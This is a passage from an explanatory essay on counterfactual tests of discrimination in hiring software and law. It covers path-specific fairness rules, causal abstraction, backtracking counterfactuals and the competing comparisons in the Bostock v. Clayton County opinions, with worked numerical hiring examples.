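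Q(1) × T(Q(0)).

The applicant must have their actual degree status when the employer reads the application, but must take the test with the degree status they would have had in category 0.

If everyone would have the same degree status in either category, half of the applicants in category 1 would be shortlisted, as they are now. If a person's status in one category is unrelated to their status in the other, a quarter would be. If everyone's status would be reversed, none would. An experimenter could assign categories, degrees and test results at random and get identical data in all three cases, because no experiment puts the same person in both categories. Stronger assumptions can settle the answer. For example, if the score is the sum of contributions from the degree and the test, the average score would not depend on how the two statuses are paired, although the share of applicants above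 a cutoff still could.

The tests that Kilbertus and colleagues propose avoid this limit. They set a proxy or a resolving variable to chosen values and compare the results across a population, so they don't require knowing what the same person's degree status would be in both categories.

### Rules that only a lottery satisfies

Knowing all the causal effects doesn't guarantee that a path-specific rule will lead to sensible decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores both by preparing students for college and in other ways, such as through access to test coaching. The college allows race to influence its decisions through preparation but forbids any other influence through the test. Opportunities lie on both the allowed and the forbidden paths, so Avin, Shpitser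 and Pearl's result applies, but Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that the college knows the effects.

Their version of the rule is

E[D(Π, A, a′) | X] = E[D | X],

where Π is the set of forbidden paths, X is what the college observes, D is the decision, and D(Π, A, a′) is the decision if race changed to a′ along those paths only. Among applicants with the same race and score, the expected share admitted must be the same with and without the change.

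Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, in this example, the college can obey the rule only by giving every applicant the same chance of admission. The rule requires the chance of the applicants most likely to be admitted to equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been with a different race. An average can equal the highest chance only if everyone included in it has that chance. So if those applicants might have had any test score with a different race, everyone of the other race must also have the highest chance. Applying the rule to any remaining applicants gives them the highest chance too. If the college also considers a variable that race doesn't affect, such as age in their example, it can distinguish applicants by age but still not by test score.

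The proof requires that an applicant with any given score might have had any other score if race had changed along the forbidden path. If the change would instead add the same number of points to everyone's score, the proof fails, and the college can use a different cutoff for each group. The hiring example works this way when U is the same in both categories, so a cutoff of six years for category 0 and four for category 1 satisfies the plain rule. If a person's background in one category is unrelated to their background in the other and could take any value, only a lottery satisfies the rule. No experiment can distinguish these two cases, so employers could not learn from data whether the rule lets them consider experience at all.

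The lottery result also requires the equality to hold for every combination of observed features. Some versions of path-specific fairness require it only on average or within broader groups. For these, Nilforoshan and colleagues have a second result, which holds for almost every distribution of applicants under fairly mild conditions. For any policy that obeys the rule, there is another feasible policy that every decision-maker in a certain set would prefer. In the college example, these decision-makers all want more graduates but differ in how much they value diversity, if at all. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could have had both more graduates and a more diverse class by dropping the rule.

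This is a serious objection to using such a rule to improve outcomes for a disadvantaged group. It is weaker against someone who thinks certain influences are wrong whatever their results, because the class of decision-makers excludes such people. The best policies in the comparison also generally set a separate cutoff for each race, which a rule against direct influence is meant to prevent.

### Does splitting the paths answer the modularity argument?

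Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that separating causal paths relies on modularity, so their argument applies more strongly to path-specific rules than to the plain test. This is true even though path-specific rules seem to concede something to the plain test's critics, since they no longer treat a category as a single cause whose effects are all suspect.

How much this matters depends on the path. The score of 50 is a fact about the hiring software, so a rule that the output must not depend on the category entered has a clear meaning, as does the rule about names. This is true even if 50 is not the score the same person would get if their race were different.

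But a developer can satisfy a rule against direct effects by deleting the category from the inputs. Nabi and Shpitser note that in a linear model, reducing the direct effect to zero amounts to deleting the category. The rule then permits everything that deletion permits, including scoring people by ZIP code. Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which variables the diagram contains. If the diagram omits experience, the hiring equations reduce to S = 60 − 25A + 10U, and all 25 points become a direct effect. Software has a list of inputs that settles which effects are direct, but a human employer has no such list.

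A rule that forbids more than deletion does has to cover indirect paths, and then it needs E(0) = 7, a claim about society that we cannot check by running the software. A rule that separates two routes out of the same variable needs a further assumption. For example, to distinguish the effect of schooling on preparation from its effect on test scores, we have to suppose that a student's schooling could differ for one purpose and stay the same for the other. The nicotine patch makes this easy to suppose for smoking, and a changed entry on a form makes it easy for the direct path, but nothing comparable separates the various things a school does for its students.

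Calling a path acceptable can also mean taking a side in the dispute about what race is. If an employer counts the two missing years of experience against an applicant, the thin view implies that the employer is only considering one of the category's effects, while the thick view implies that the employer may be penalizing part of the category, even if a diagram shows experience as a permitted mediator. Dividing the paths therefore doesn't answer the modularity argument. It lets a regulator choose a rule that depends less on modularity, but such a rule forbids less.

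### Who decides which paths are acceptable

The people who develop these methods mostly leave it to others to choose which paths to forbid. Nabi and Shpitser call this a "domain specific issue". Plečko and Bareinboim assign the task of interpreting fairness measures to social scientists, policymakers and legal experts, among others, and propose causal diagrams as a common language between these groups and engineers. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes the choice of paths as out of scope, but suggests that comparing predictions under different restrictions could help people make it.

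*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* says that one advantage of causal language is that it can make value judgments more explicit. In the COMPAS experiment, for example, anyone who thinks that discriminatory policing inflates Black defendants' records can see that the assumption to reject is that race is allowed to affect the prediction through prior convictions. But making these judgments explicit also gives organizations an easy way to comply. If an employer persuades a regulator to accept every mediator as a business necessity, it only has to block the direct path.

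Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, separate deciding which causal paths to allow from enforcing that decision. Their system is for organizations, such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau, that train a model together without pooling their data. A policy sorts the features into those the protected attribute doesn't affect, permitted mediators and impermissible proxies. To help people write the policy, the system checks whether a deliberately blurred summary of the attribute improves the prediction of each feature. Wasif and colleagues say that this check does not identify causes and that their contribution is enforcing a policy, not choosing it. In tests on credit, healthcare and criminal justice data, their method reduced by up to 98%, compared with strong alternatives, the share of individual decisions that flipped when the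 attribute changed.

The method generates a second version of each person, with the permitted mediators edited to suit a different value of the attribute, and penalizes the model for treating the two versions differently. If experience is a permitted mediator in the hiring example, the method would compare the applicant who has five years with a version who has seven. Chiappa and Gillam's rule instead keeps a permitted mediator at its actual value and allows the software to score five years lower than seven. Wasif and colleagues describe their aim as making decisions stable under such edits, not as removing every effect that runs through mediators. A low flip rate is good evidence of that stability, but it doesn't show that the model blocks the forbidden paths and leaves the permitted ones open.

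## Treating the category as a summary of lower-level features

Path-specific rules still put a category and the features that may be part of it into one causal diagram. Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard avoid this in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* by describing the same people with two models. The *low-level* model contains detailed features such as names, schooling and dress, and the *high-level* model contains the category and whatever it affects. The paper uses an *alignment* to map combinations of low-level features to categories.

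Researchers call this way of relating a coarse causal model to a finer one *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which looks for understandable algorithms that accurately simplify the inner workings of AI models.

In the version of the paper that uses gender as its example, the low-level features include a person's name and pronouns, clothing and makeup, and whether they attended a women's college. None of these is necessary or sufficient for a change of gender. But if someone who had identified as a man changed their name from Andrew to Anne, adopted she/her pronouns, began wearing skirts and makeup, and enrolled at a women's college, they would plausibly have transitioned. The mapping from features to gender can ignore features such as birthday. Any theory of what makes up a category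 can supply the mapping, including theories that constructionists reject.

The modularity argument was that nobody can change a category without changing its constituents. Mossé and colleagues agree, but think modularity has to hold only within a model, so this is a problem only if the category and its constituents appear in the same one. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its shade, yet nobody concludes that color has no effects. In their framework, changing someone's gender likewise consists of changing some of the features that make it up.

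The low-level model therefore has to be modular too. Someone might hold that race, gender and class are parts of one another, with no more basic features underneath. Mossé and colleagues set this possibility aside, partly because they assume that the critics don't rely on such thorough skepticism. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that a name changes how people read the rest of a résumé, which suggests that low-level features can also be hard to separate. This is less of a problem for scoring software, because a name and a number of years are separate entries in a file and an auditor can edit either one alone.

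### The bird that pecks at red

Mossé and colleagues explain the framework with a bird that has learned to peck at objects of any shade of red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because the object was red. The low-level model lists individual shades, and the high-level model has only red and blue. The mapping counts shades such as crimson and scarlet as red, and shades such as cyan and turquoise as blue.

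Repainting the object from crimson to cyan stops the pecking, and so does repainting it from scarlet to turquoise. "If the object had been blue, the bird would not have pecked" is therefore true, even though it doesn't say which blue. The mapping has *causal consistency*, which means that every low-level way of making the same high-level change has the same effect. More formally, take any low-level intervention I. One can carry it out in the low-level model and translate the result into high-level terms, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the high-level model. The mapping τ is consistent if both routes lead to the same probabilities:

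τ(P_low^I) = P_high^τ(I)

Here P_low^I is the distribution of the low-level variables after the intervention I, τ(I) is the corresponding high-level intervention, and P_high^τ(I) is the distribution of the high-level variables after τ(I).

A bird that pecks only at crimson will peck at a blue object painted crimson but ignore one painted scarlet, although both are now red. The mapping from shades to colors is still a correct account of what red is, but the question of whether this bird would have pecked if the blue object had been red has no single answer. Whether a counterfactual about a category has a definite meaning therefore depends on what the bird, employer or software responds to, as well as on what the category consists of.

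### Two ways to reach the same cholesterol level

Tolbert used total cholesterol as an example of an ambiguous cause. Spirtes and Scheines work through a hypothetical numerical version in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their example, total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of its two parts, protective HDL and harmful LDL, is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
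|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In their imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so about 48% get heart disease. Setting everyone's total to medium could reduce that rate to 10% or raise it to 80%. Observing people who already have a medium total doesn't tell us which would happen, because about 61% of them get heart disease, a rate neither intervention would produce.

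Spirtes and Scheines would accept several answers to the question of what a medium total does to the risk. A researcher could report both figures, average them according to how likely each way of changing the total is, or admit that the question has no determinate answer. Reporting one figure as if it were the only one would be misleading. A randomized trial would mislead in this way, because it tests one drug or diet, and researchers couldn't tell from its data that another would have had the opposite effect. An audit study that changes only names has the same limitation if researchers claim that it measures the effect of race.

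The ambiguity disappears if the risk depends only on the total. In a second version of the example, the risk is 10% with a low total, 30% with a medium total and 80% with a high total, so setting the total to medium gives 30% however one does it. But HDL also affects the risk of another disease, which is 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low, so a medium total still has no single effect on that disease. A mapping can therefore be consistent for one outcome and inconsistent for another.

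Spirtes and Scheines point out that this agreement requires two risks to be exactly equal, and standard methods for inferring causes from data assume that such coincidences don't happen. The bird's responses, by contrast, match because it learned to respond to red as such. An employer who judges an applicant's race and then reacts only to that judgment resembles the bird, since any cue that changes the judgment has the same effect. Software that weights names, addresses and work histories separately is more like the body's response to cholesterol, and there is no reason to expect all its responses to match.

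### Three ways to leave a category

To apply this to the hiring example, suppose that category 1 has two constituents, as a thick constructionist might hold. One is a name typical of the category (N = 1). The other is having lost two years of work to earlier employers' prejudice (L = 1). The mapping counts people with both as category 1 and everyone else as category 0. The software deducts five points for the name:

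E = 6 − 2L + U

S = 10E − 5N

The applicant with five years of experience has N = 1, L = 1 and U = 1, and scores 45. Any of the following changes would put the applicant in category 0.

| What changes | Experience | Score | Gain | Shortlisted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 5 years | 50 | 5 | No |
| Lost years only | 7 years | 65 | 20 | Yes |
| Both | 7 years | 70 | 25 | Yes |

Each row here is a complete change of category. The same numbers appeared when the rule separated causal paths, but there the gains of 5 and 20 points were parts of one change. The high-level model must have one score for this applicant in category 0, but there are three in the low-level model. Causal consistency therefore fails, and a rule about what would have happened "had the applicant been in category 0" does not specify a single effect.

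For some applicants, the rule gives the same verdict whichever of the three changes it refers to. Someone in category 1 with six years of experience scores 55, and the changes raise this to 60, 75 and 80. Each change puts this applicant on the shortlist, so the software breaks the rule. Someone with three years scores 25 and would miss the shortlist after any of the changes, so the software complies. The verdict depends on which change the rule refers to only for applicants with at least four but less than six years of experience.

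A regulator could remove the ambiguity by requiring the decision to stay the same for every way of leaving the category. The software would then have to ignore names and also give two years back to everyone who had lost them. A rule that mentioned only names would be just as definite and much easier to follow.

Another option is to change the mapping by counting each of the four combinations of name and lost years as its own category. Every change of category then has a definite effect on the score, but the categories are just a list of the features. Mossé and colleagues consider a milder version of this for gender. If people treat gender-conforming and gender-nonconforming men very differently, a model with separate values for the two groups will be more consistent than one with a single value for men. Each such division makes the counterfactual more definite but takes the category further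 from the one used in most laws.

The framework also explains what a résumé audit has to assume. Changing Anne to Andrew changes the gender that an employer is likely to associate with the résumé. So does changing Barnard, a women's college, to Columbia. If the mapping is causally consistent, both swaps measure the effect of gender. If employers respond differently to the two swaps, the name swap measures one of several effects. Mossé and colleagues leave open which is the case.

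### How much inconsistency is acceptable

Since exact consistency is so demanding, Mossé and colleagues also define an approximate version. For every intervention I,

D(τ(P_low^I), P_high^τ(I)) < ε,

where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are and ε is the largest difference one is willing to accept. The same idea works with scores. If the high-level model says that leaving category 1 adds 15 points, it is never wrong by more than 10, since the true gains are 5, 20 and 25. An error of that size might not matter in a study of average scores. It matters a great deal to an applicant who is exactly 15 points short of the shortlist.

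Someone also has to choose how to combine the effects into one. The ordinary average of the three gains is about 16.7 points, which would give the applicant 61.7 and a place on the shortlist. Mossé and colleagues mention as alternatives the geometric mean, here about 13.6 points, which would give 58.6 and a rejection, and the largest effect, here 25 points. They look beyond ordinary averages because the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that to understand discrimination against women, one should look at the experience of especially marginalized women, namely Black women. The geometric mean seems a poor way to act on this argument, because it is zero whenever one way of making the change has no effect.

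In the version of the paper that uses race as its example, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* calls the success of approximate consistency "largely an empirical question". Nobody can tell from a definition of race whether employers respond similarly to all the features that make it up. Researchers would have to vary the features, separately and together, and compare the results. Race might summarize the features well in some settings but not in others. Tolbert doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough to make racial categories explanatory, and Mossé and colleagues accept that they could lack this uniformity. In their terms, the mapping would then not be consistent across settings.

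The gender version calls this "both a normative and empirical question", which is more accurate. Even though we know every effect exactly in the hiring example, people could still disagree about whether the gains of 5, 20 and 25 points are close enough to count as one effect.

The framework therefore answers the objection that a change of category is meaningless, at least for anyone who can say what the category consists of. But the hiring example shows how easily "had the category been different" can still refer to several changes, and the framework doesn't settle which of them matters morally.

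### Changing the person or changing the norms

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann proposed a constitutive counterfactual, a counterfactual about what a category would come to mean if society's practices were different. The race version of *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* includes something similar. It distinguishes *attribute discrimination*, in which a person's category causes worse treatment, from *norm discrimination*, which concerns the social norms that make the category what it is.

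The society that steers people with attached earlobes away from mathematics illustrates the difference. To look for attribute discrimination, we ask whether an applicant would have been admitted with different earlobes under that society's norms. To look for norm discrimination, we ask how the applicant would have fared with the same earlobes if the society had attached no importance to them. In terms of the two models, the first comparison changes the person's category and keeps the mapping fixed, while the second changes the norms that the mapping depends on.

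This makes the critics' question easier to answer than it first appeared. In the hiring example, suppose earlier employers had never held the applicant's name against anyone. The applicant would keep the name, have seven years of experience and score 65 with the present software. However, in a society with different norms, the developers might never have deducted five points for the name, and the score would then be 70. An employer also can't change a society's norms to comply with a rule. Norm discrimination therefore suits a study of how a society treats a group better than a test that one piece of software must pass. The gender version of the paper omits the distinction.

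### Keeping the category and changing the background

In all the tests so far, we imagine a different category, name or feature and ask what the decision would have been. We can also imagine a different decision and ask what would have had to be different to produce it. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) defines this other kind of counterfactual for structural causal models.

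Their example is a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot? An intervention changes only whether he shoots, as if his gun had jammed, so the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner dies. A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps every causal law, including the one that both riflemen shoot whenever the captain signals. If the first rifleman didn't shoot, then the captain didn't signal and the court gave no order, so the prisoner lives. Psychologists have found that people use both readings, backtracking more often when asked about the causes of the imagined event and mostly not when asked about its effects.

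Usually many different backgrounds would fit the imagined event. In the original hiring example, the applicant in category 1 with five years of experience could have scored 65 by having seven years, or by being in category 0 and having six and a half. von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore add a distribution, P_B(U* | U), which gives the probability of each alternative background U* given the actual background U. It normally assigns more probability to backgrounds close to the actual one, but the person building the model has to choose it, and different choices can give different answers.

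*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) uses this method without changing anyone's category. Its example is an employer who offers a job to anyone who either belongs to the majority group or is qualified. Minority applicants therefore need qualifications to get an offer, while majority applicants don't. The rule is discriminatory, and one can see this without imagining a minority applicant as a member of the majority. The method sets no variable from outside, so it doesn't assume modularity.

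To turn this into a test, an auditor chooses an *opportunity set*, O, of changeable features that represent a person's opportunities. A system treats groups g and g′ equally if

P(O* | Ŷ* = y, G = g) = P(O* | Ŷ* = y, G = g′)

for every result y. The asterisks mark imagined values and G is the group. In words, the circumstances in which people get each result should be the same for both groups. A related test compares *effort*, the distance between people's present features and the features they would need for the other result.

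In the hiring example, let the background factor U be the opportunity set, and suppose it has the same distribution in both categories. With the original score, applicants in category 0 make the shortlist if U is at least 0, while those in category 1 need at least 2.5, so the software fails. Deleting the category lowers the second threshold only to 2, so the software still fails. The corrected score, 10E + 20A, makes both thresholds 0 and passes. The plain test gave the same verdicts when U was the same in either category, but now the auditor doesn't have to know how much experience a particular applicant would have had in the other category.

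### What a backtracking rule can forbid

A backtracking rule can forbid a system from demanding more of one group than of another. What counts as demanding more depends on the opportunity set. If the set contains years of experience instead of U, even a lottery for places on the shortlist fails the test, although a lottery was sometimes the only way to satisfy a path-specific rule. It fails because applicants in category 1 average four years of experience and those in category 0 average six, and a lottery leaves that difference unchanged among the people it selects.

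Bynum and colleagues found this in simulated hiring data with age as the protected category. When qualifications were balanced across age groups, any model that used only changeable features passed their individual version of the test. When age-related circumstances affected one qualification, no model passed, not even one that predicted at random. With that qualification left out of the opportunity set, a model could pass by using neither the qualification nor the circumstances that affected it. They also reanalyzed the law school data from the 2017 paper. With the entrance-exam score in the opportunity set, all four of their predictors failed, including one built to satisfy ordinary counterfactual fairness.

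They conclude that fairness may require changing the process that produced the imbalance, rather than the model. That diagnosis is reasonable, but a rule that no available model can satisfy gives a developer little guidance. Removing a feature from the opportunity set solves this by treating its imbalance as morally acceptable, as labeling a variable "resolving" did for path-specific rules. The results also depend on whether effort is measured for individuals or for groups. In the simulations, individuals needed larger changes to reverse their results when qualifications were unbalanced, but comparisons of whole groups often showed the opposite.

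A backtracking rule also can't forbid a category from *causing* a decision. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if two models have the same variables and background factors, and the same background always produces the same values in both, then every backtracking counterfactual has the same answer in both. The models can still differ in what causes what. With the score 10E, for example, the plain counterfactual test finds a violation if people in category 1 lost two years of experience because of prejudice, but not if they lost them because they grew up in a town with few jobs. The backtracking test with U as the opportunity set finds the same unequal thresholds in both cases.

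Someone who cares about unequal opportunities whatever their origin may welcome this, but it doesn't help a candidate who wants to know whether she was rejected because of her race. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accordingly present backtracking as a complement to interventions, suited to diagnosing how a result came about. They suggest exploring its use in fairness because people dispute whether interventions on race or gender make sense.

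Backtracking can also fail to give an answer when the imagined result conflicts with the causal laws. If the software never shortlisted anyone in category 1, no change of background could put such an applicant on the list. The distribution on one side of the equation would then be undefined, so the test could not detect the most extreme discrimination possible unless the rule counted an undefined result as a violation.

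## What to hold fixed when the category changes

Every version of the counterfactual rule requires someone to decide what changes along with a person's category and what stays the same. The plain test lets an applicant's experience change, a name test keeps it fixed, and a path-specific rule leaves the choice to whoever lists the allowed paths. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court divided over such a choice, although for the purposes of the case nobody disputed why the employers had acted.

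A Georgia county fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, for conduct "unbecoming" a county employee soon after he joined a gay softball league. The Supreme Court decided his case together with those of a gay skydiving instructor and a transgender funeral home worker. The Court held, six to three, that Title VII's ban on firing anyone "because of" their sex covers firing someone for being gay or transgender.

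Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relies on *but-for causation*. One thing is a but-for cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Gorsuch wrote that to look for such a cause, we "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The majority didn't need the weaker standard available since 1991, which lets employees win some cases by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if it made no difference to the outcome.

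### Two ways to change an employee's sex

Suppose an employer fires gay men and lesbians and keeps everyone else.

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Fires him | Keeps him |
| Woman | Keeps her | Fires her |

A man attracted to men loses his job. His sex seems to have made a difference if we compare him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept the job, but not if we compare him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have lost it. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, yet they lead to opposite conclusions.

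Any two of an employee's sex, the sex they are attracted to, and whether they are gay or straight determine the third by definition. Nobody can therefore change an employee's sex and keep both of the other facts. Changing only the sex of a gay man would produce a lesbian attracted only to men. An auditor could enter that combination into software that stores each fact separately, and might get a score, but the record could not describe anyone.

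The way developers describe people can therefore determine an audit's result. Suppose one version of a hiring program receives each applicant's sex and the sex they are attracted to, and rejects anyone for whom the two match. Changing only the entry for sex changes the decision. Another version receives each applicant's sex and orientation, and rejects anyone whose orientation is gay. Changing only the entry for sex now has no effect. Yet both versions make the same decision about every real applicant. Editing one entry in a file is a well-defined test, but its result depends on which other entries the file contains.

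### The majority and the dissents

The majority kept attraction fixed. In its example, an employer has two employees who are both attracted to men and, in the employer's view, differ only in sex. If the employer fires the man for this attraction, it fires him for something it accepts in a woman.

The employers objected that this comparison also changes the man's orientation, and that he should be compared with a lesbian instead. Gorsuch replied that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer who fires both gay men and lesbians doubles its liability rather than escaping it. Sex also doesn't have to be the only cause. If you open a window because the house is hot and the air outside is cool, the cool air is one cause of your decision, even though you would also have opened the window if the house had been cold and the air outside warm.

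His best argument is about an employer who wants to bring back the gender roles of the 1950s and hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. A woman who applies to be a mechanic would have got the job as a man. The employer could object that this comparison also changes whether the applicant conforms to traditional roles. He could instead compare her with a man who applies to be a secretary, whom he would also reject. Nobody would accept this defense, although it has the same form as the argument for keeping orientation fixed.

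Justice Samuel Alito answered in his dissent that the majority "loads the dice" by calling its two employees identical apart from sex. To an employer who objects to gay employees, he argued, the two also differ in sexual orientation. Alito added a lesbian and a straight man to the example. This employer fires the gay man and the lesbian, who are both attracted to their own sex but differ in their sex and in whether they are attracted to men.

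Alito also argued that an employer could apply such a policy without knowing anyone's sex, for example by asking applicants to tick a box if they are gay. Gorsuch replied that applicants can't tell whether to tick the box without considering their own sex. He compared it to a single box for anyone who is Black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks that box discriminates even without learning which applies. Alito thought the comparison failed because race and religion are both on Title VII's list and sexual orientation is not.

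Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate dissent relied on the ordinary meaning of the law. He imagined an employer who has to fire two of the same four employees. An employer hostile to women would fire the two women, and an employer hostile to gay people would fire the gay man and the lesbian. Kavanaugh considered these distinct biases and thought few people would describe the second as discrimination because of sex.

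Neither comparison is stricter than the other in every case. One test case, from a 2020 opinion piece in The Washington Post, is an employer who fires all bisexual workers and no one else. A man attracted to both sexes would lose his job, and so would a woman attracted to both. The table applies each comparison to this policy and three others.

| Policy | Change sex, keep attraction | Change sex, keep orientation |
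|---|---|---|
| Reject all women | Decision changes | Decision changes |
| Reject gay men and lesbians | Decision changes | No change |
| Reject everyone attracted to men | No change | Decision changes |
| Reject everyone who is bisexual | No change | No change |

The policy of rejecting everyone attracted to men passes the majority's comparison, although it would exclude most women. It would fail the employers' comparison, because a straight man would get the job that a straight woman was refused. A regulator could require software to pass both comparisons. For people attracted to only one sex, the decision would then have to be the same in all four cells of the first table, so the rule would forbid using sex, attraction or orientation. The rule is definite, but it forbids more than sex discrimination as the dissenters understood it.

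Alito doesn't seem to choose between comparisons on purely causal grounds either. Several courts have held that an employer who refuses to hire people in interracial relationships discriminates by race. If we change an employee's race but keep the relationship interracial, the employer's decision stays the same. Alito still treated this as race discrimination, because bans on "race-mixing" helped keep Black people in an inferior position. He argued that hostility to gay people has no comparable history as a means of subjugating men or women. The counterfactuals have the same structure in both cases, so his distinction depends on the history and purpose of the two practices.

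The ruling's outcome won wide praise, but *Bostock Was Bogus* (Berman and Krishnamurthi, 2021) notes that the majority's reasoning got a more mixed response.

### Does either comparison isolate sex?

In *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman argued before the *Bostock* ruling that neither side's comparison changed only the employee's bodily sex. If a man attracted to men had been a woman attracted to men, the attraction would have conformed to social expectations instead of defying them. For the woman's attraction to defy those expectations too, she would have to be attracted to women. The three wanted the employees to win, but thought both sides were wrong to look for the effect of an individual's sex.

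Dembroff and colleagues argue that people choose a comparison according to what they already think is wrong. At the hearing, the Court discussed a man who uses the women's shower at work. The employers' side compared him with a woman who uses the men's shower and found equal treatment. Comparing him with a woman who uses the women's shower would make separate showers look like sex discrimination. Dembroff and colleagues also say that conservatives tend to prefer the broader change in cases about sex but the narrow change in cases about race, where the narrow change counts against affirmative action.

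Dembroff and colleagues would replace the counterfactual test with a *social explanation*. A court would establish which expectations go with being a man or a woman, then whether those expectations explain the employer's decision, and then whether the decision was wrongful. This approach can cover cases that the counterfactual test would miss. For example, an employer might fire both men and women for being emotive, sensitive and caring, because he looks down on qualities he considers effeminate. Changing an employee's sex would not change his decision, but Dembroff and colleagues think it could still be "because of sex".

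This approach has drawbacks. Dembroff and colleagues accept that it removes the usual distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. For example, a rule against promoting anyone who has ever been late or missed work disadvantages women because they do more caregiving, and social expectations explain that result too. Like Kohler-Hausmann's earlier article, their essay also leaves out the moral theory needed to decide which results are wrongful.

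Dembroff and colleagues are right that neither comparison isolates sex, but each has a definite answer. Gorsuch and Alito agreed about what the employer would do to each of the four employees, so there was nothing left to find out. This makes counterfactual tests look less useful in *Bostock* than they are. An auditor of unfamiliar software usually doesn't know how it would treat the other applicants, so a comparison chosen in advance can show the auditor something new. Dembroff and colleagues themselves see a use for changing an employee's sex and keeping some behavior fixed. If the outcome changes, we learn that people judge the behavior differently in men and women.

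### A man and a woman in skirts

The same choice arises in an audit that uses actors instead of résumés. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court casuistry on sex differences* mocks the majority's reasoning with the example of a man and a woman who come to work in identical dresses and high heels. If auditors send an equally qualified man and woman to job interviews in skirts, their clothes match, but only the man is dressed unconventionally. Putting him in trousers would make both candidates conventionally dressed, but in different clothes.

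A matched pair may also represent two very different groups. Suppose an employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Two of the men and 400 of the women wear skirts, and everyone else wears trousers. The employer has a 10% chance of offering a job to a man in a skirt and a 50% chance of offering one to anyone else.

The gap between a man and a woman in the same clothes would depend on the clothes: 40 percentage points in skirts and zero in trousers. Auditors could instead average over clothing, but they would have to choose whose mix of clothing to use. If men dressed as the women in this group do, their average chance would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%, which is 16 points below the women's 50%. If women dressed as the men do, their chance would still be 50%, while the men's is 0.002 × 10% + 0.998 × 50% = 49.92%, a gap of 0.08 points.

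The 40-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how this employer treats men in general, since it describes two men in 1,000. It is still the right figure for those two men if they are entitled to wear what female applicants wear. A pair should be typical if we use it to describe an employer's hiring as a whole, but an atypical applicant can still have a fair complaint.

Sometimes the comparison group is empty. If no man in the records wears a skirt, researchers can't use those records to estimate how employers treat such men. This is the lack of overlap that worries Tolbert. Researchers could still send a male actor in a skirt to apply. The experiment would show how the employer treats a kind of applicant it has not yet had, and a legislator might want to protect the first real one. But researchers would be wrong to report the result as the effect of sex on existing applicants.

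### Is the rule still causal?

A counterfactual rule may look like a moral rule in causal language if people choose the comparison by deciding what treatment applicants are owed. Hu argues in Phenomenal World (2020) that any distinction between direct and indirect effects of race is ambiguous until someone says what race is and what makes racial discrimination wrong. Careful experiments and statistics can't remove the ambiguity. In *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, Hu suggests that lawyers might overlook this because a simplified empirical analysis lets them avoid moral and political disputes they would otherwise have to settle.

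The problem also arises outside social categories. Statham (2018), in *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement*, examines the debate over alternative energy and argues that people's values affect more than which particular event they pick out as a cause.

One can reply that a moral judgment may determine what a rule requires even if no moral judgment is needed to check whether someone has obeyed it. Legislators set a speed limit by weighing safety against convenience, but a camera can measure whether a car exceeds it. Similarly, a regulator could require a hiring decision to stay the same when an applicant's sex changes and the sex they are attracted to does not. The regulator would have moral reasons for choosing that comparison, but people who reject those reasons can still establish whether a piece of software meets the requirement, because that is a fact about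 the software.

McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, offers some support for keeping norms and causation apart. In experiments, people are more likely to call something a cause if it violates a norm. McDonald argues that this doesn't make causation normative, and that an account without norms explains the evidence better. But this work is about which of several factors people call the cause. The dispute in *Bostock* was about which alternative to compare with what happened, so McDonald's argument doesn't settle it.

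The speed-limit reply works only if the rule lists what stays fixed. Suppose a rule instead requires the same decision when sex changes and "everything an employer may fairly consider" stays the same. An auditor has to make a moral judgment in every case, and two auditors with the same data can disagree. The phrase "without regard to race" in the US credit regulation similarly leaves open what stays fixed. Such a rule is not yet a causal specification, although a court or regulator could turn it into one.

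Hu's argument is stronger against the idea that we can first draw a neutral causal diagram and then add our values. "Wears a skirt" and "dresses unconventionally" can both be true of the same man, and a researcher who includes only one of them as a variable has already favored a comparison. Choosing how to map detailed features to a category raises the same difficulty. Researchers' moral judgments can therefore affect which variables a diagram contains and which difference they call the effect of sex, but not whom the employer would fire.

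Stating the judgment openly also limits how people can use the result. A lawyer who compares a gay man with a straight woman because firing gay people seems wrong can't then present the result as independent proof that firing them is wrong. The danger of treating it as independent proof is greatest when a court sees only the final number. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann warn that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, which would let those researchers' studies establish or discredit discrimination claims in court.

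### What agreement would settle

If everyone agreed on what to keep fixed, developers would know in advance what the rule required. Auditors of the same hiring software would also reach the same verdict if everyone agreed to keep an applicant's experience fixed. If everyone agreed to let it change, auditors could still disagree about how much experience the applicant would have had in the other category.

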